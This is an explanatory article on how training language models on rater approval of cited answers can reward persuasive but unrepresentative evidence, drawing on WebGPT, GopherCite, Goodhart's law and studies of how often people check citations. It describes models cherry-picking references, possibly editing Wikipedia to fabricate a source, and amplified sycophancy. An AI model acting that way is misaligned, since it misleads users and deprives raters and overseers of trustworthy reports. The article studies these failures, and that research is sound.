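# Why optimizing rater approval of supported answers selects for persuasive evidence

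## How models are trained to back answers with evidence

A large language model can write a fluent answer to almost any factual question, and its errors are as fluent as its correct answers. Since about 2021, developers have therefore trained models to attach evidence to what they write, such as a quotation from a web page or a citation to a study. The early systems used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people judged good. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns a question into an answer with evidence. The people who judge are called raters, and AI systems now often take their place. Approval is a rater's verdict that an answer is good and well supported, or better than a rival answer.

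Training on rater approval rewards whatever evidence raters approve of, and raters usually see only a small part of what the model could have shown them. If a passage can win approval without actually supporting the answer, training may favour such passages over evidence that would hold up when checked. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers, which describe two of the earliest systems trained this way, both raise this problem.

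### Why raters see evidence at all

Suppose a rater has to grade an explanation of why a phone's touchscreen ignores a gloved finger. Without sources, the rater must know the physics or look it up. If the answer comes with a quoted passage, the rater only has to compare two short texts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI designed *WebGPT* (2021) around this difference. They argued that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging an arbitrary claim, which may be technical, subjective or vague. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, so raters agree more often and the developers need fewer judgments.

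Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made much the same case for GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They preferred a short verbatim quotation to a link because a rater can judge a few sentences faster than a whole page.

However, the rater now judges only whether the passage supports the answer, not whether the answer is true, and the policy selects the passage.

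### WebGPT

WebGPT started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and gave it a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its own past actions. It then either sent a query to the Bing search engine, followed a link, scrolled, searched the page for a phrase, or quoted an extract. Each extract was stored with its page's title and domain. Once browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

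The team first trained the policy to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question, each answer with its own references, and produced about 21,500 comparisons. In the full procedure, a rater judged how trustworthy each source was, marked the level of support for every claim, and then gave an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, however, the team required the steps before the verdict only a tenth of the time, and it used only the verdict in training. The team did not require raters to do their own research, which it considered difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

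Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so the team trained a reward model, a second model that predicts rater judgments and stands in for the raters during training. It takes a question and an answer with references, and returns a single number. The numbers work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two scores matters. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

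P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The team tried n = 4, 16 and 64. This leaves the policy itself unchanged and costs only extra computation at the moment of answering. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's parameters so that its typical answer scores higher. For this the team used

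reward = r(answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's choices of words have moved from those of the imitation-trained model it started as, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. A policy that drifts far from that range can find answers that score highly and that raters would not in fact like, a failure known as overoptimization.

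Both methods raised approval. Raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its plain imitation-trained answers 68% of the time, while answers from reinforcement learning won 58% of comparisons with the same baseline. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons. These raters applied the same criteria that had shaped the reward model, so their preferences are weak evidence of what a stricter check would have found. In another test, the team removed the references and asked new raters to compare the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers, telling them to look up unfamiliar claims with a search engine. The new raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Convincing references cannot explain that result, although a popular Reddit answer is easier to beat than one from a careful demonstrator.

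### GopherCite

GopherCite searched less than WebGPT and had stricter rules for the form of its evidence. The system passed the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gave the retrieved text to the policy, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. The policy then wrote a claim, the title of a document and one quotation from it. A constraint on the output forced the quotation to match the source word for word. This prevented invented quotations, but the policy still selected which genuine sentences to show.

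The team collected about 5,000 good examples by prompting Gopher for candidate answers and having people select the best, and used them to teach the policy the format. Raters then compared pairs of answers and checked each one for two properties:

- **Plausible.** The answer is "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". Off-topic or incoherent answers fail.
- **Supported.** The evidence "must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". A rater who knew the answer to be false, or who needed more information before accepting it, had to withhold this mark.

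Raters were supposed to prefer an answer with both marks to one without them. Otherwise they used their own judgment, with some guidance to favor answers that were helpful and answers that gave them less to read.

Whether a passage convinces someone depends partly on what that person already knows. The rule about answers known to be false helps only when the rater happens to know better, and a rater who had never heard of the contrary evidence had no way to find it. Menick and colleagues told raters to use only the information in the rating app and to avoid tools such as Google Search. They hid the page's address and, in the instructions for Wikipedia quotations, told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. They did this because they wanted to know whether the quotation was enough on its own. They also warned raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model. A suspicious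 rater could therefore reject a weak quotation, but could not discover that a strong-looking one was unrepresentative.

The reward model, a smaller Gopher model trained on 33,242 rated pairs, received the question, the answer and the chosen quotation but, like the raters, none of the surrounding document. If the sentence after the quotation substantially qualified it, neither the rater nor the reward model would have access to that sentence.

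From there the procedure resembled WebGPT's. The team used reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and best-of-n with up to 64 samples. They went through the cycle of rating and retraining four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations. On a filtered set of factual search queries, raters marked 50% of the fine-tuned model's first answers as both plausible and supported, and 80% when the reward model picked the best of 64. On questions from ELI5, the share rose from 36% to 67% when the team combined reinforcement learning with a choice among 16 samples. The test sets had little more than a hundred questions each, but gains of thirty points are well outside the margin of error.

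### The warnings in both papers

Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not those references reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. Cherry-picking here means showing the favourable evidence in the evidence pool (everything the policy could have shown for that question) and leaving out the unfavourable evidence. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. They also imagined a cruder version, in which a model with access to web forms edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. Reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model ever happened to try it, but WebGPT's browser did not allow such edits.

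The WebGPT paper cites the model's habit of accepting the assumptions built into a question as an early sign of cherry-picking. Asked why the government faked the moon landing, a model with this habit looks for reasons instead of disputing the premise. The evidence is thin, so the warning about cherry-picking rests mainly on the incentive to win raters' approval. The team wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, in sceptical, neutral and affirming versions. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The wording had no clear effect on whether an answer endorsed or rejected the false belief, and all the models rejected such beliefs more often than they endorsed them. The team also tested only models that already used best-of-n and did not put the same questions to the imitation-trained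 models, so it is unclear whether the habit came from approval training or from GPT-3 and the search engine.

Menick and colleagues gave the more concrete example of a model that supports its claim by citing a study whose result several other studies failed to replicate. The study exists and the quotation is exact, so a rater who follows the instructions, stays inside the app and does not know about the failed replications has every reason to approve. The paper lists contentious claims as a special case, where a model quotes one side of an open dispute as though the matter were settled. It also reports that answers to a set of trick questions often passed as supported despite being false. Both teams suggested debate, in which models also search for evidence against a claim, as a possible remedy.

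### How developers train cited answers now

Many developers now train research agents, models that search many documents and write a report with citations, often using an AI grader to rate the results. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, with a reasoning model that grades each response against a known answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised the rubrics during training and added a separate reward for citations that support the claims they accompany. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a professional research model with an AI judge that compares each claim with the documents cited in the same paragraph. A claim earns 1 if the documents entail it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they contradict it. The judge does not consider documents that the paragraph doesn't cite, but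 a different reward checks whether the report covers points that human experts listed in advance.

### Apparent support, verified support and Goodhart's law

A homeowner is choosing a builder, and one candidate brings three letters from delighted clients. The letters seem to be strong evidence that the builder is reliable. How well evidence seems to back a claim to a person who does not check is its apparent support. The homeowner's sister then phones the builder's other clients and finds that twelve out of thirty had to call in somebody else to repair the work. The letters are genuine, but their verified support is weak. Verified support is how well evidence backs a claim once a competent checker has read the sources and looked for contrary evidence. Persuasive evidence is evidence whose apparent support exceeds its verified support.

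Letters from past clients may once have been a fair guide to builders, because good builders received more of them. If every homeowner starts to hire by letters, builders will ask their happiest clients to write and keep quiet about the rest, and the next homeowner will learn less from the letters. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure is optimized.

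Research agents offer examples of both ideas. Shao and colleagues mention policies that raise their citation precision score by copying retrieved text word for word. The copied text matches its source but gives the reader no synthesis. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited web addresses traced back to a single original source. An answer can therefore pass as correct while appearing to have more independent support than it does, though this finding does not show that training caused the duplication.

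In the WebGPT and GopherCite procedures, Goodhart's law can apply at two points. First, the reward model may stop predicting what raters approve of, which developers can detect by showing the optimized answers to raters again. Second, rater approval may stop being a reliable sign that the sources, when checked, support the answer. Repeating the ratings with the same raters and instructions will not reveal this second failure, because the raters will approve the answers again. To detect it, someone has to open the sources and look for what the policy left out.

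## The argument, premise by premise

Nakano and colleagues needed only a sentence to warn that their training might reward cherry-picking. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The policy's reward depends on whether raters approve of its answers.
2. Raters check the evidence only some of the time.
3. Apparent support and verified support can differ.
4. The policy usually has several pieces of evidence to choose from.
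5. Training makes the policy do more of whatever raters approve of.

If all five are true and raters check rarely enough, training moves the policy towards persuasive evidence.

### What supports the premises

Developers make the reward depend on rater approval when they set up the training, as the WebGPT and GopherCite teams did. Shin (2026) argues more generally in *The Compliance Gap* that if a reward depends only on the text a model produces, two policies can earn the same reward while behaving very differently out of sight, and training does not favour the better one. For a policy that cites evidence, this hidden behaviour includes reading a contrary passage and leaving it out.

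How often raters check depends largely on what a check costs them, and even WebGPT's raters could usually skip the full procedure.

Unchecked evidence can do harm because sound evidence does not always look best, as *Search Arena* (2025) suggests. The study modelled how users chose between answers from AI search systems, and counted the citations that supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to the claims beside them. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so both were associated with nearly the same gain in preference. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

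Experts seem harder to impress with citations. Researchers who compared answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found that researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations from more varied sources. In 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, answers whose in-text citations didn't match their reference lists were less likely to win. These are correlations, but they suggest that the difference between apparent and verified support varies considerably between groups of raters.

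AI judges that cannot open the sources have to assess them by appearance. Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference lists of some answers, left the answers unchanged, and asked four AI judges to choose again. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer led to the right pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. A reader who wanted to check the answer would probably mind the wrong addresses most.

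The argument also assumes that the policy can choose among pieces of evidence. If only one relevant passage exists, the policy can only show it or decline to answer. Web search usually offers many more, and best-of-n widens the choice further. Nakano and colleagues suggested that best-of-64 may have beaten reinforcement learning partly because the model could visit many more websites and then judge what it found with hindsight.

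### The approval formula

Suppose a policy has to back the answer that standing desks ease back pain, and it has found two passages. One is a dry, hedged sentence from a review of many trials. The other reports a striking result from one small trial. Three probabilities determine how often raters approve of each passage:

- q is the chance that the rater checks the evidence.
- v is the chance that the evidence survives a check.
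- p is the chance that a rater who does not check approves of it on appearance.

The overall chance of approval is then

A = q·v + (1 − q)·p

The formula assumes that a check settles the matter, so that a rater who checks ignores how the passage first looked.

Let the plain passage from the review have v = 0.9 and p = 0.6, and let the persuasive passage from the small trial have v = 0.5 and p = 0.9. These numbers are invented for the example. They give

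A(plain) = 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q

A(persuasive) = 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.4q

If raters never check, they approve of the persuasive passage 90% of the time and the plain one 60%. If they always check, they approve of the persuasive passage 50% of the time and the plain one 90%. The two passages earn equal approval when the rate of checking, q, is 3/7, or about 43%. Below that rate, the persuasive passage earns more approval.

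More generally, let Δp be the persuasive passage's lead on appearance and Δv the plain passage's lead under a check. The persuasive passage earns more approval whenever

q < Δp / (Δp + Δv)

With leads of 0.3 and 0.4, this gives 3/7 again. If the plain passage were only slightly sounder, with a lead of 0.03 when checked, raters would have to check about 91% of the time to reverse the ranking, but choosing the wrong passage would then do little damage. The worrying cases are those where the passages differ greatly in soundness and raters still check less often than the threshold.

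The value of v depends on what a check involves. A rater who opens the cited page and confirms the quotation has not looked for contrary evidence, so a one-sided selection of true statements will pass. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tested slanted documents about public controversies. Human reviewers examined a sample of 252 and found that all of them were clearly one-sided, even though the supplied sources supported every verifiable claim.

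Suppose that the two passages about standing desks each pass 95% of such shallow checks. The persuasive passage then scores 0.9 + 0.05q and the plain one 0.6 + 0.35q. The persuasive passage stays ahead unless raters check every time, in which case the two tie. More checking therefore may not help if the checks miss what is wrong with the evidence.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses a similar mixture to model scientific publishing. With probability q, reviewers score a paper on its real merit, and otherwise they score it on merit plus an error. A researcher divides a unit of effort between doing sound work and making the paper look good. Suppose effort spent on soundness initially adds to the score at a rate of 0.6, with diminishing returns after that, while effort spent on appearance adds at a rate of 1, but only when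 reviewers do not check. The expected return on appearance is 1 − q. When q is 0.4 or less, that return is at least 0.6, so the researcher does best by putting no effort into soundness.

This condition does not depend on how well a venue's scores currently track merit, so a respected venue may already be past the threshold. Similarly, a policy may present good evidence early in training because of how it started out, so its early behaviour is a poor guide to what the reward favours.

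### Evidence that is hard to check

The argument so far assumes that raters are equally likely to check either passage. In practice, q depends on the evidence. A rater can read a short public web page in a minute, but may not bother to check a long technical report behind a paywall.

The way evidence is presented also affects how well people verify claims. In an experiment in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when they saw evidence sentences in ranked order, and 74% of the time when they saw a preselected set. With the ranked sentences, they also read less, an average of 2.48 sentences compared with 3.85. The experiment did not measure whether people chose to check, but they probably check more often when it takes less work.

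According to the formula, approval changes with q at the rate v − p. Making a check less likely therefore raises approval only when p is greater than v, that is, when the evidence looks better than it is. The two passages respond in opposite ways:

| Passage | Approval if raters check 20% of the time | Approval if raters check 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive (v = 0.5, p = 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.66 |
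| Plain (v = 0.9, p = 0.6) | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Training on approval thus penalizes a policy for making its evidence easy to check when that evidence is weak but looks strong. It rewards the policy for doing so when the evidence is sound but unimpressive, so such training does not always favour obscure sources.

The ranking can also reverse if one passage is harder to check. If raters check both passages half the time, the plain one leads by 0.75 to 0.70. If the small trial appears only in a source that raters open a quarter of the time, its approval rises to 0.80, above the plain passage's 0.75. This assumes p stays fixed. Raters who distrust sources they cannot easily open would approve passages from them less often on appearance, and the advantage would shrink or disappear.

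### How training enlarges a small lead

Suppose raters check 20% of the time, so that they approve of the persuasive passage 82% of the time and the plain one 66%. Suppose also that a rater comparing two answers judges each independently, prefers an approved answer to a rejected one, and otherwise chooses at random. The rater then prefers the answer with the persuasive passage (1 + 0.82 − 0.66)/2 = 58% of the time. An accurate reward model of the kind WebGPT used would score that answer about 0.32 points higher.

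Training can turn this modest preference into a nearly universal one. Under a reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If the policy began by using the two passages equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up using the persuasive one about 96% of the time. Best-of-4 sampling has a similar effect. The reward model always scores the persuasive answer higher, so the plain passage is selected only if all four samples use it, which happens once in sixteen times. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so real shifts would be less extreme.

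Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under idealized training, a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the starting policy's answers, those with the trait have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than those without it. The size of the change is also proportional to the product of the shares of starting answers with and without the trait, so this training can't change how common persuasive evidence is if the starting policy always or never shows it.

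Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimization can improve or worsen answers, depending on which ones receive higher reward. In the example of the two passages, the direction of this effect changes when the rate of checking crosses 3/7.

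Training can select for persuasive evidence even if the policy has no intention to deceive. A policy might vary at random between quoting reviews and quoting single trials. If raters approve of the single trials more often, training makes those quotations more likely, even if the policy contains no information about what raters believe or how sound the trials are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A policy that did aim to mislead might find persuasive evidence faster, but approval would reinforce the use of such evidence with or without that aim.

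### A weak and a strong conclusion

The argument can support a weak conclusion, that training increases persuasiveness faster than verified support, or a strong one, that verified support falls.

Whether the weak or the strong conclusion holds depends partly on where the policy starts. If a policy starts by quoting loosely related passages with v = 0.4 and p = 0.4, and training leads it to the small trial about standing desks, with v = 0.5 and p = 0.9, its evidence becomes much more convincing and slightly sounder. The weak conclusion is then true and the strong one false. A policy that started with the review would go from v = 0.9 to v = 0.5, and the strong conclusion would be true. A policy that first learns to imitate careful human researchers can therefore lose more soundness. Approval rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

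Research on Goodhart's law uses "weak" and "strong" a little differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure fades among the top candidates. The weak conclusion about evidence includes both the benign and useless cases. Whether training reaches the harmful case depends on how hard it optimizes and on what the evidence pool contains.

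### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection to a goal. For cited answers, the measure is apparent support and the goal is verified support.

A regressional effect arises because any imperfect measure contains some error. The passage that looks best out of a hundred probably supports the answer well, but raters have probably overrated it too. Suppose verified support and the raters' errors are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of apparent support then brings, on average, V/(V + E) points of verified support, where V is the variance of verified support and E is the variance of the errors. If V is twice E, that is two thirds of a point. Verified support rises more slowly than apparent support, but it keeps rising, so this effect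 alone leads only to the weak conclusion, never to the strong one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable.

Extremal effects occur when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Among ordinary passages, an exact figure may indicate careful research. A policy that searches thousands of pages for impressive figures may quote advertisements, where exactness is very little evidence of such care. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

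Optimizing a proxy can also make results worse by the true measure. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a second, "gold" reward model served as the true measure, and its scores first rose and then fell as optimization against the first model continued. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal effects. According to its analysis, collecting new feedback during training reduces these effects but not the regressional ones. The experiments did not cover mistakes in the raters' judgments, such as choosing an option that only appears to be what they want.

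In a causal effect, someone acts on the measure in a way that does not improve the goal. Thorough research tends to produce both good support and many citations, but adding irrelevant citations to a finished answer does not improve its support. The votes in *Search Arena* suggest that approval might still rise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores.

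Adversarial effects involve an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who rely on the measure. The variety closest to training on approval is the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras. Developers likewise give the policy the measure to pursue. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases in which the agent changes the world, as the breeders did, from those in which it only applies more selection. Editing Wikipedia to create a source would change the world in this sense. Cherry-picking from existing pages is selection, and it works by adding to regressional or extremal effects.

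*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, objects that the adversarial category may be too broad to be useful. Cited answers support this objection, because cherry-picking is adversarial when classified by the incentive, but regressional or extremal when classified by which passages the policy selects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the label only to policies that actively manipulate the measure, and considers the models in its experiments too weak to do so. The argument does not need an adversarial effect in this narrower sense, because selection from a pool of genuine passages is enough.

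## How much raters check, and what checking costs

The approval formula used a fixed rate of checking, but each rater decides whether to check. A check is worthwhile when the chance that it changes the verdict, multiplied by the loss from a wrong verdict, outweighs the time and effort it takes.

### The decision to check

Suppose a rater thinks that 90% of cited answers are sound, loses $2 by approving an unsound one, and needs $1 worth of time to check. Without a check, the rater approves. A check changes that verdict only when the answer is unsound, so it saves an average of 0.1 × $2 = $0.20, and the rater will not spend $1 on it. At a wage of $15 an hour, 20 cents pays for 48 seconds, which is enough time to reread a quotation but rarely enough to read the page it came from.

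This assumes that a check always finds the fault. If the rater only confirms that the quotation appears on the page, and this exposes half of the unsound answers, the check is worth just 10 cents.

A more suspicious rater may not check either. Suppose a wrong rejection also costs $2. A rater who thinks half the answers are sound loses $1 on average by guessing, which is exactly the cost of a check. More trusting raters lose less than $1 by approving everything, and more suspicious raters lose less than $1 by rejecting everything, so no rater gains by checking at these prices.

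The $2 is the rater's own loss. A wrong approval may cost the developer much more, because the reward model is trained on it, but that affects the rater's decision only if the developer passes some of the cost on to the rater.

### How trust reduces checking

Checks become less valuable as the rater's trust grows. If the rater thinks 98% of answers are sound, a check saves only 4 cents on average.

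A rater can stop checking for good reasons and then miss a later decline in the answers. Suppose a check costs 30 cents, and a new rater starts with the expectations of someone who has seen six sound answers and four unsound ones. The rater estimates a 40% chance that an answer is unsound, which makes a check worth 80 cents, so the rater checks everything. After seventeen sound answers in a row, the estimate has fallen to 4 in 27. A check is now worth just under 30 cents, and the rater stops. If training then moves the policy towards persuasive evidence, the rater won't notice, because only a check would reveal the change.

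*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) starts from a related idea of the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This fits Baier's idea, but participants may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have come to doubt it after finding a poor source.

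### Audits and penalties

A developer can raise the rater's loss by re-examining a random share of approved answers and charging a penalty for each wrong approval. If a is the share audited and F is the penalty, a wrong approval costs the rater $2 + aF on average. With one answer in ten unsound, a $1 check pays when

0.1 × (2 + aF) > 1

so aF must exceed $8. If a check costs only 25 cents, aF needs to exceed just 50 cents.

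| Share of approvals audited | Penalty needed if a check costs $1 | Penalty needed if a check costs $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than $160 | more than $10 |
| 10% | more than $80 | more than $5 |
| 25% | more than $32 | more than $2 |

Few raters would accept an $80 fine for a task that pays a few dollars. A modest penalty would be enough if checks were quicker, for example because raters were shown the cited passage in its original context. A developer could also mix in answers known to be unsound and tell raters it is doing so. If this raised the unsound share from 10% to 30%, a check would be worth 60 cents before any penalty.

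If the developer audits only approvals, a rater can avoid every penalty by rejecting everything. When 90% of answers are sound, a wrong rejection must cost the rater more than about $1.11 for a $1 check to be cheaper than rejecting without checking.

An audit has to establish verified support, but common quality controls test only whether verdicts are consistent. *SciArena* had a second expert judge 400 of its comparisons, and the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Raters who judged their own comparisons again at least two weeks later repeated their verdicts 94% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) asked people which of two sentences more needed a citation, repeated two items in each batch, and kept only submissions with consistent answers. Such controls catch careless voting, but raters who judge by appearance will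 also tend to agree, so high agreement is not evidence that they opened a source.

### How often people open sources

Most of the available data on checking come from ordinary users, who rarely open cited sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary above the search results, led to a click on a source cited in the summary. The researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the summaries some weeks after the searches, so they probably missed some clicks, but the true rate is still unlikely to be high.

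Many searchers have little to lose from a wrong answer, which makes them a poor stand-in for raters. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students a task closer to a rater's. They asked the students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and did not mention the references. Students hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates for any of the systems. Satisfaction mostly exceeded 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references.

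In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants presumably read a source for fewer answers than that. All the checks came from 42% of the participants who saw citations.

If raters checked 10% of the time, they would approve the persuasive passage about standing desks 86% of the time and the plain one 63%. Paid raters with detailed instructions probably check more often than these users did. But users' votes can also become training data, and *Search Arena* proposes training reward models on the votes it collected.

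Click rates can also overstate checking, because people follow links for other reasons. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports link clicks on at least 15% of the results from a tool for finding papers, where users come for the links themselves. In a companion tool that writes cited reports, the click rate was 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. Users trying mainly to catch errors would have had more reason to click links in the weaker reports.

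### What there is to check

Checking every source in a cited answer can take a long time. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined answers by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews to mental-health questions, and found a median of 10 to 12 citations per English-language answer on each platform. At one minute per source, a rater earning $15 an hour would spend $2.50 worth of time checking ten sources, more than twelve times what a check was worth in the opening example. A rater who checks only one or two random sources may miss the one that matters.

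Checking can also be hardest where errors do the most harm. Participants in the study by Ando and Harada wanted citations most for medical statements. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 had no citations, while the rest averaged 8.5. Longer, more complex and riskier questions were less likely to get an answer with citations. To check an uncited answer, a reader first has to find a source.

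A model may not have read the pages it cites, though a rater might assume it has. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that, across the datasets tested, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened no more than 3.5% of the pages they cited, and two systems that used OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30%. The systems worked mostly from search results, which can include extracts, so they may have seen parts of pages they didn't open. Still, it is possible that neither the model nor the rater read the text around the extract.

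### Experiments on citations and trust

If people rarely open sources, citations could raise trust just by being there. Ding and colleagues tested this with 303 participants. Each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some, the citations were the top search results for the answer. Others saw links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

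Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants who did not hover over the citations saw only numbers, so they could not tell relevant links from random ones. Any real difference in trust between the two must therefore have come from participants who hovered, perhaps including some who found one absurd link and then distrusted later answers too. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). A little checking can therefore remove the trust gained from very bad evidence, but a link to an unrelated page is much easier to recognise than a one-sided selection of relevant studies.

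*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger randomised experiment, with 4,927 US participants and nine AI-written answers on topics such as gun control and inflation. References raised trust and willingness to share the answers, and invalid references had as large an effect as valid ones.

The second result is less striking than it sounds. In seven of the nine tasks, the researchers made the invalid version by replacing only one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one. In the other two, Google's original references were already invented. Participants could see the difference only by opening the right link, and they had little reason to try because everyone received $2.40 whatever they answered. The median participant finished the whole survey in about eleven minutes. References had no significant effect on trust for six of the nine topics, so their influence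 depends on the subject.

The two experiments found opposite relationships between clicking and trust. In Li and Aral's study, participants with more trust in the AI answers clicked more often but spent less time on them. In the smaller study, participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. People may have clicked to read further in Li and Aral's study and to verify the answers in the smaller one. Li and Aral also found that people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so references prompt some engagement as well as trust.

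Citations are an unreliable sign that an answer is correct if the reader doesn't open them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate.

### Why researchers and the public may differ

Voters in *Search Arena* similarly relied on the presence of citations. Supporting and irrelevant citations both had coefficients of just under 0.3. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit lead in either type, on the study's normalised scale, corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The voters were anonymous members of the public who had written the questions themselves. An AI model labelled the citations in about 800 conversations.

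*SciArena* found a different pattern in a similar analysis of 3,000 votes on scientific questions. Voters tended to favor answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavor those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations mattered little, with a coefficient of 0.039 compared with 0.209 in Search Arena.

Hou and colleagues found that researchers preferred fewer but more varied citations. They measured variety as entropy, which is 2 bits for an answer that cites four papers once each and zero for one that cites a single paper four times. In the SciArena comparisons, an answer that was one standard deviation ahead of its rival in variety had a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while one that was ahead by the same margin in number of citations had a 3.5-point lower chance. The effects were larger but much less certain in ResearchQA, a much smaller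 set judged by PhD-level annotators, at +11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number of citations.

The analysis holds the variety of sources fixed, so a higher count largely means more repeated citations to the same sources. The researchers may have disliked this repetition rather than long reference lists. The choice of statistical controls affects the result, because SciArena's own analysis, which did not separate variety from number, gave a slightly positive effect for the number of citations.

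Several other differences could explain why the public and the researchers responded differently:

- **Expertise.** SciArena's initial 102 raters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. A specialist who recognises a cited paper can sometimes tell from memory that it is irrelevant, which makes the check almost free.
- **Access.** The researchers in both datasets could consult the cited sources. Search Arena's answers also cited web pages that a voter could visit, so access alone probably explains little unless the researchers found the sources easier to use or had more reason to open them.
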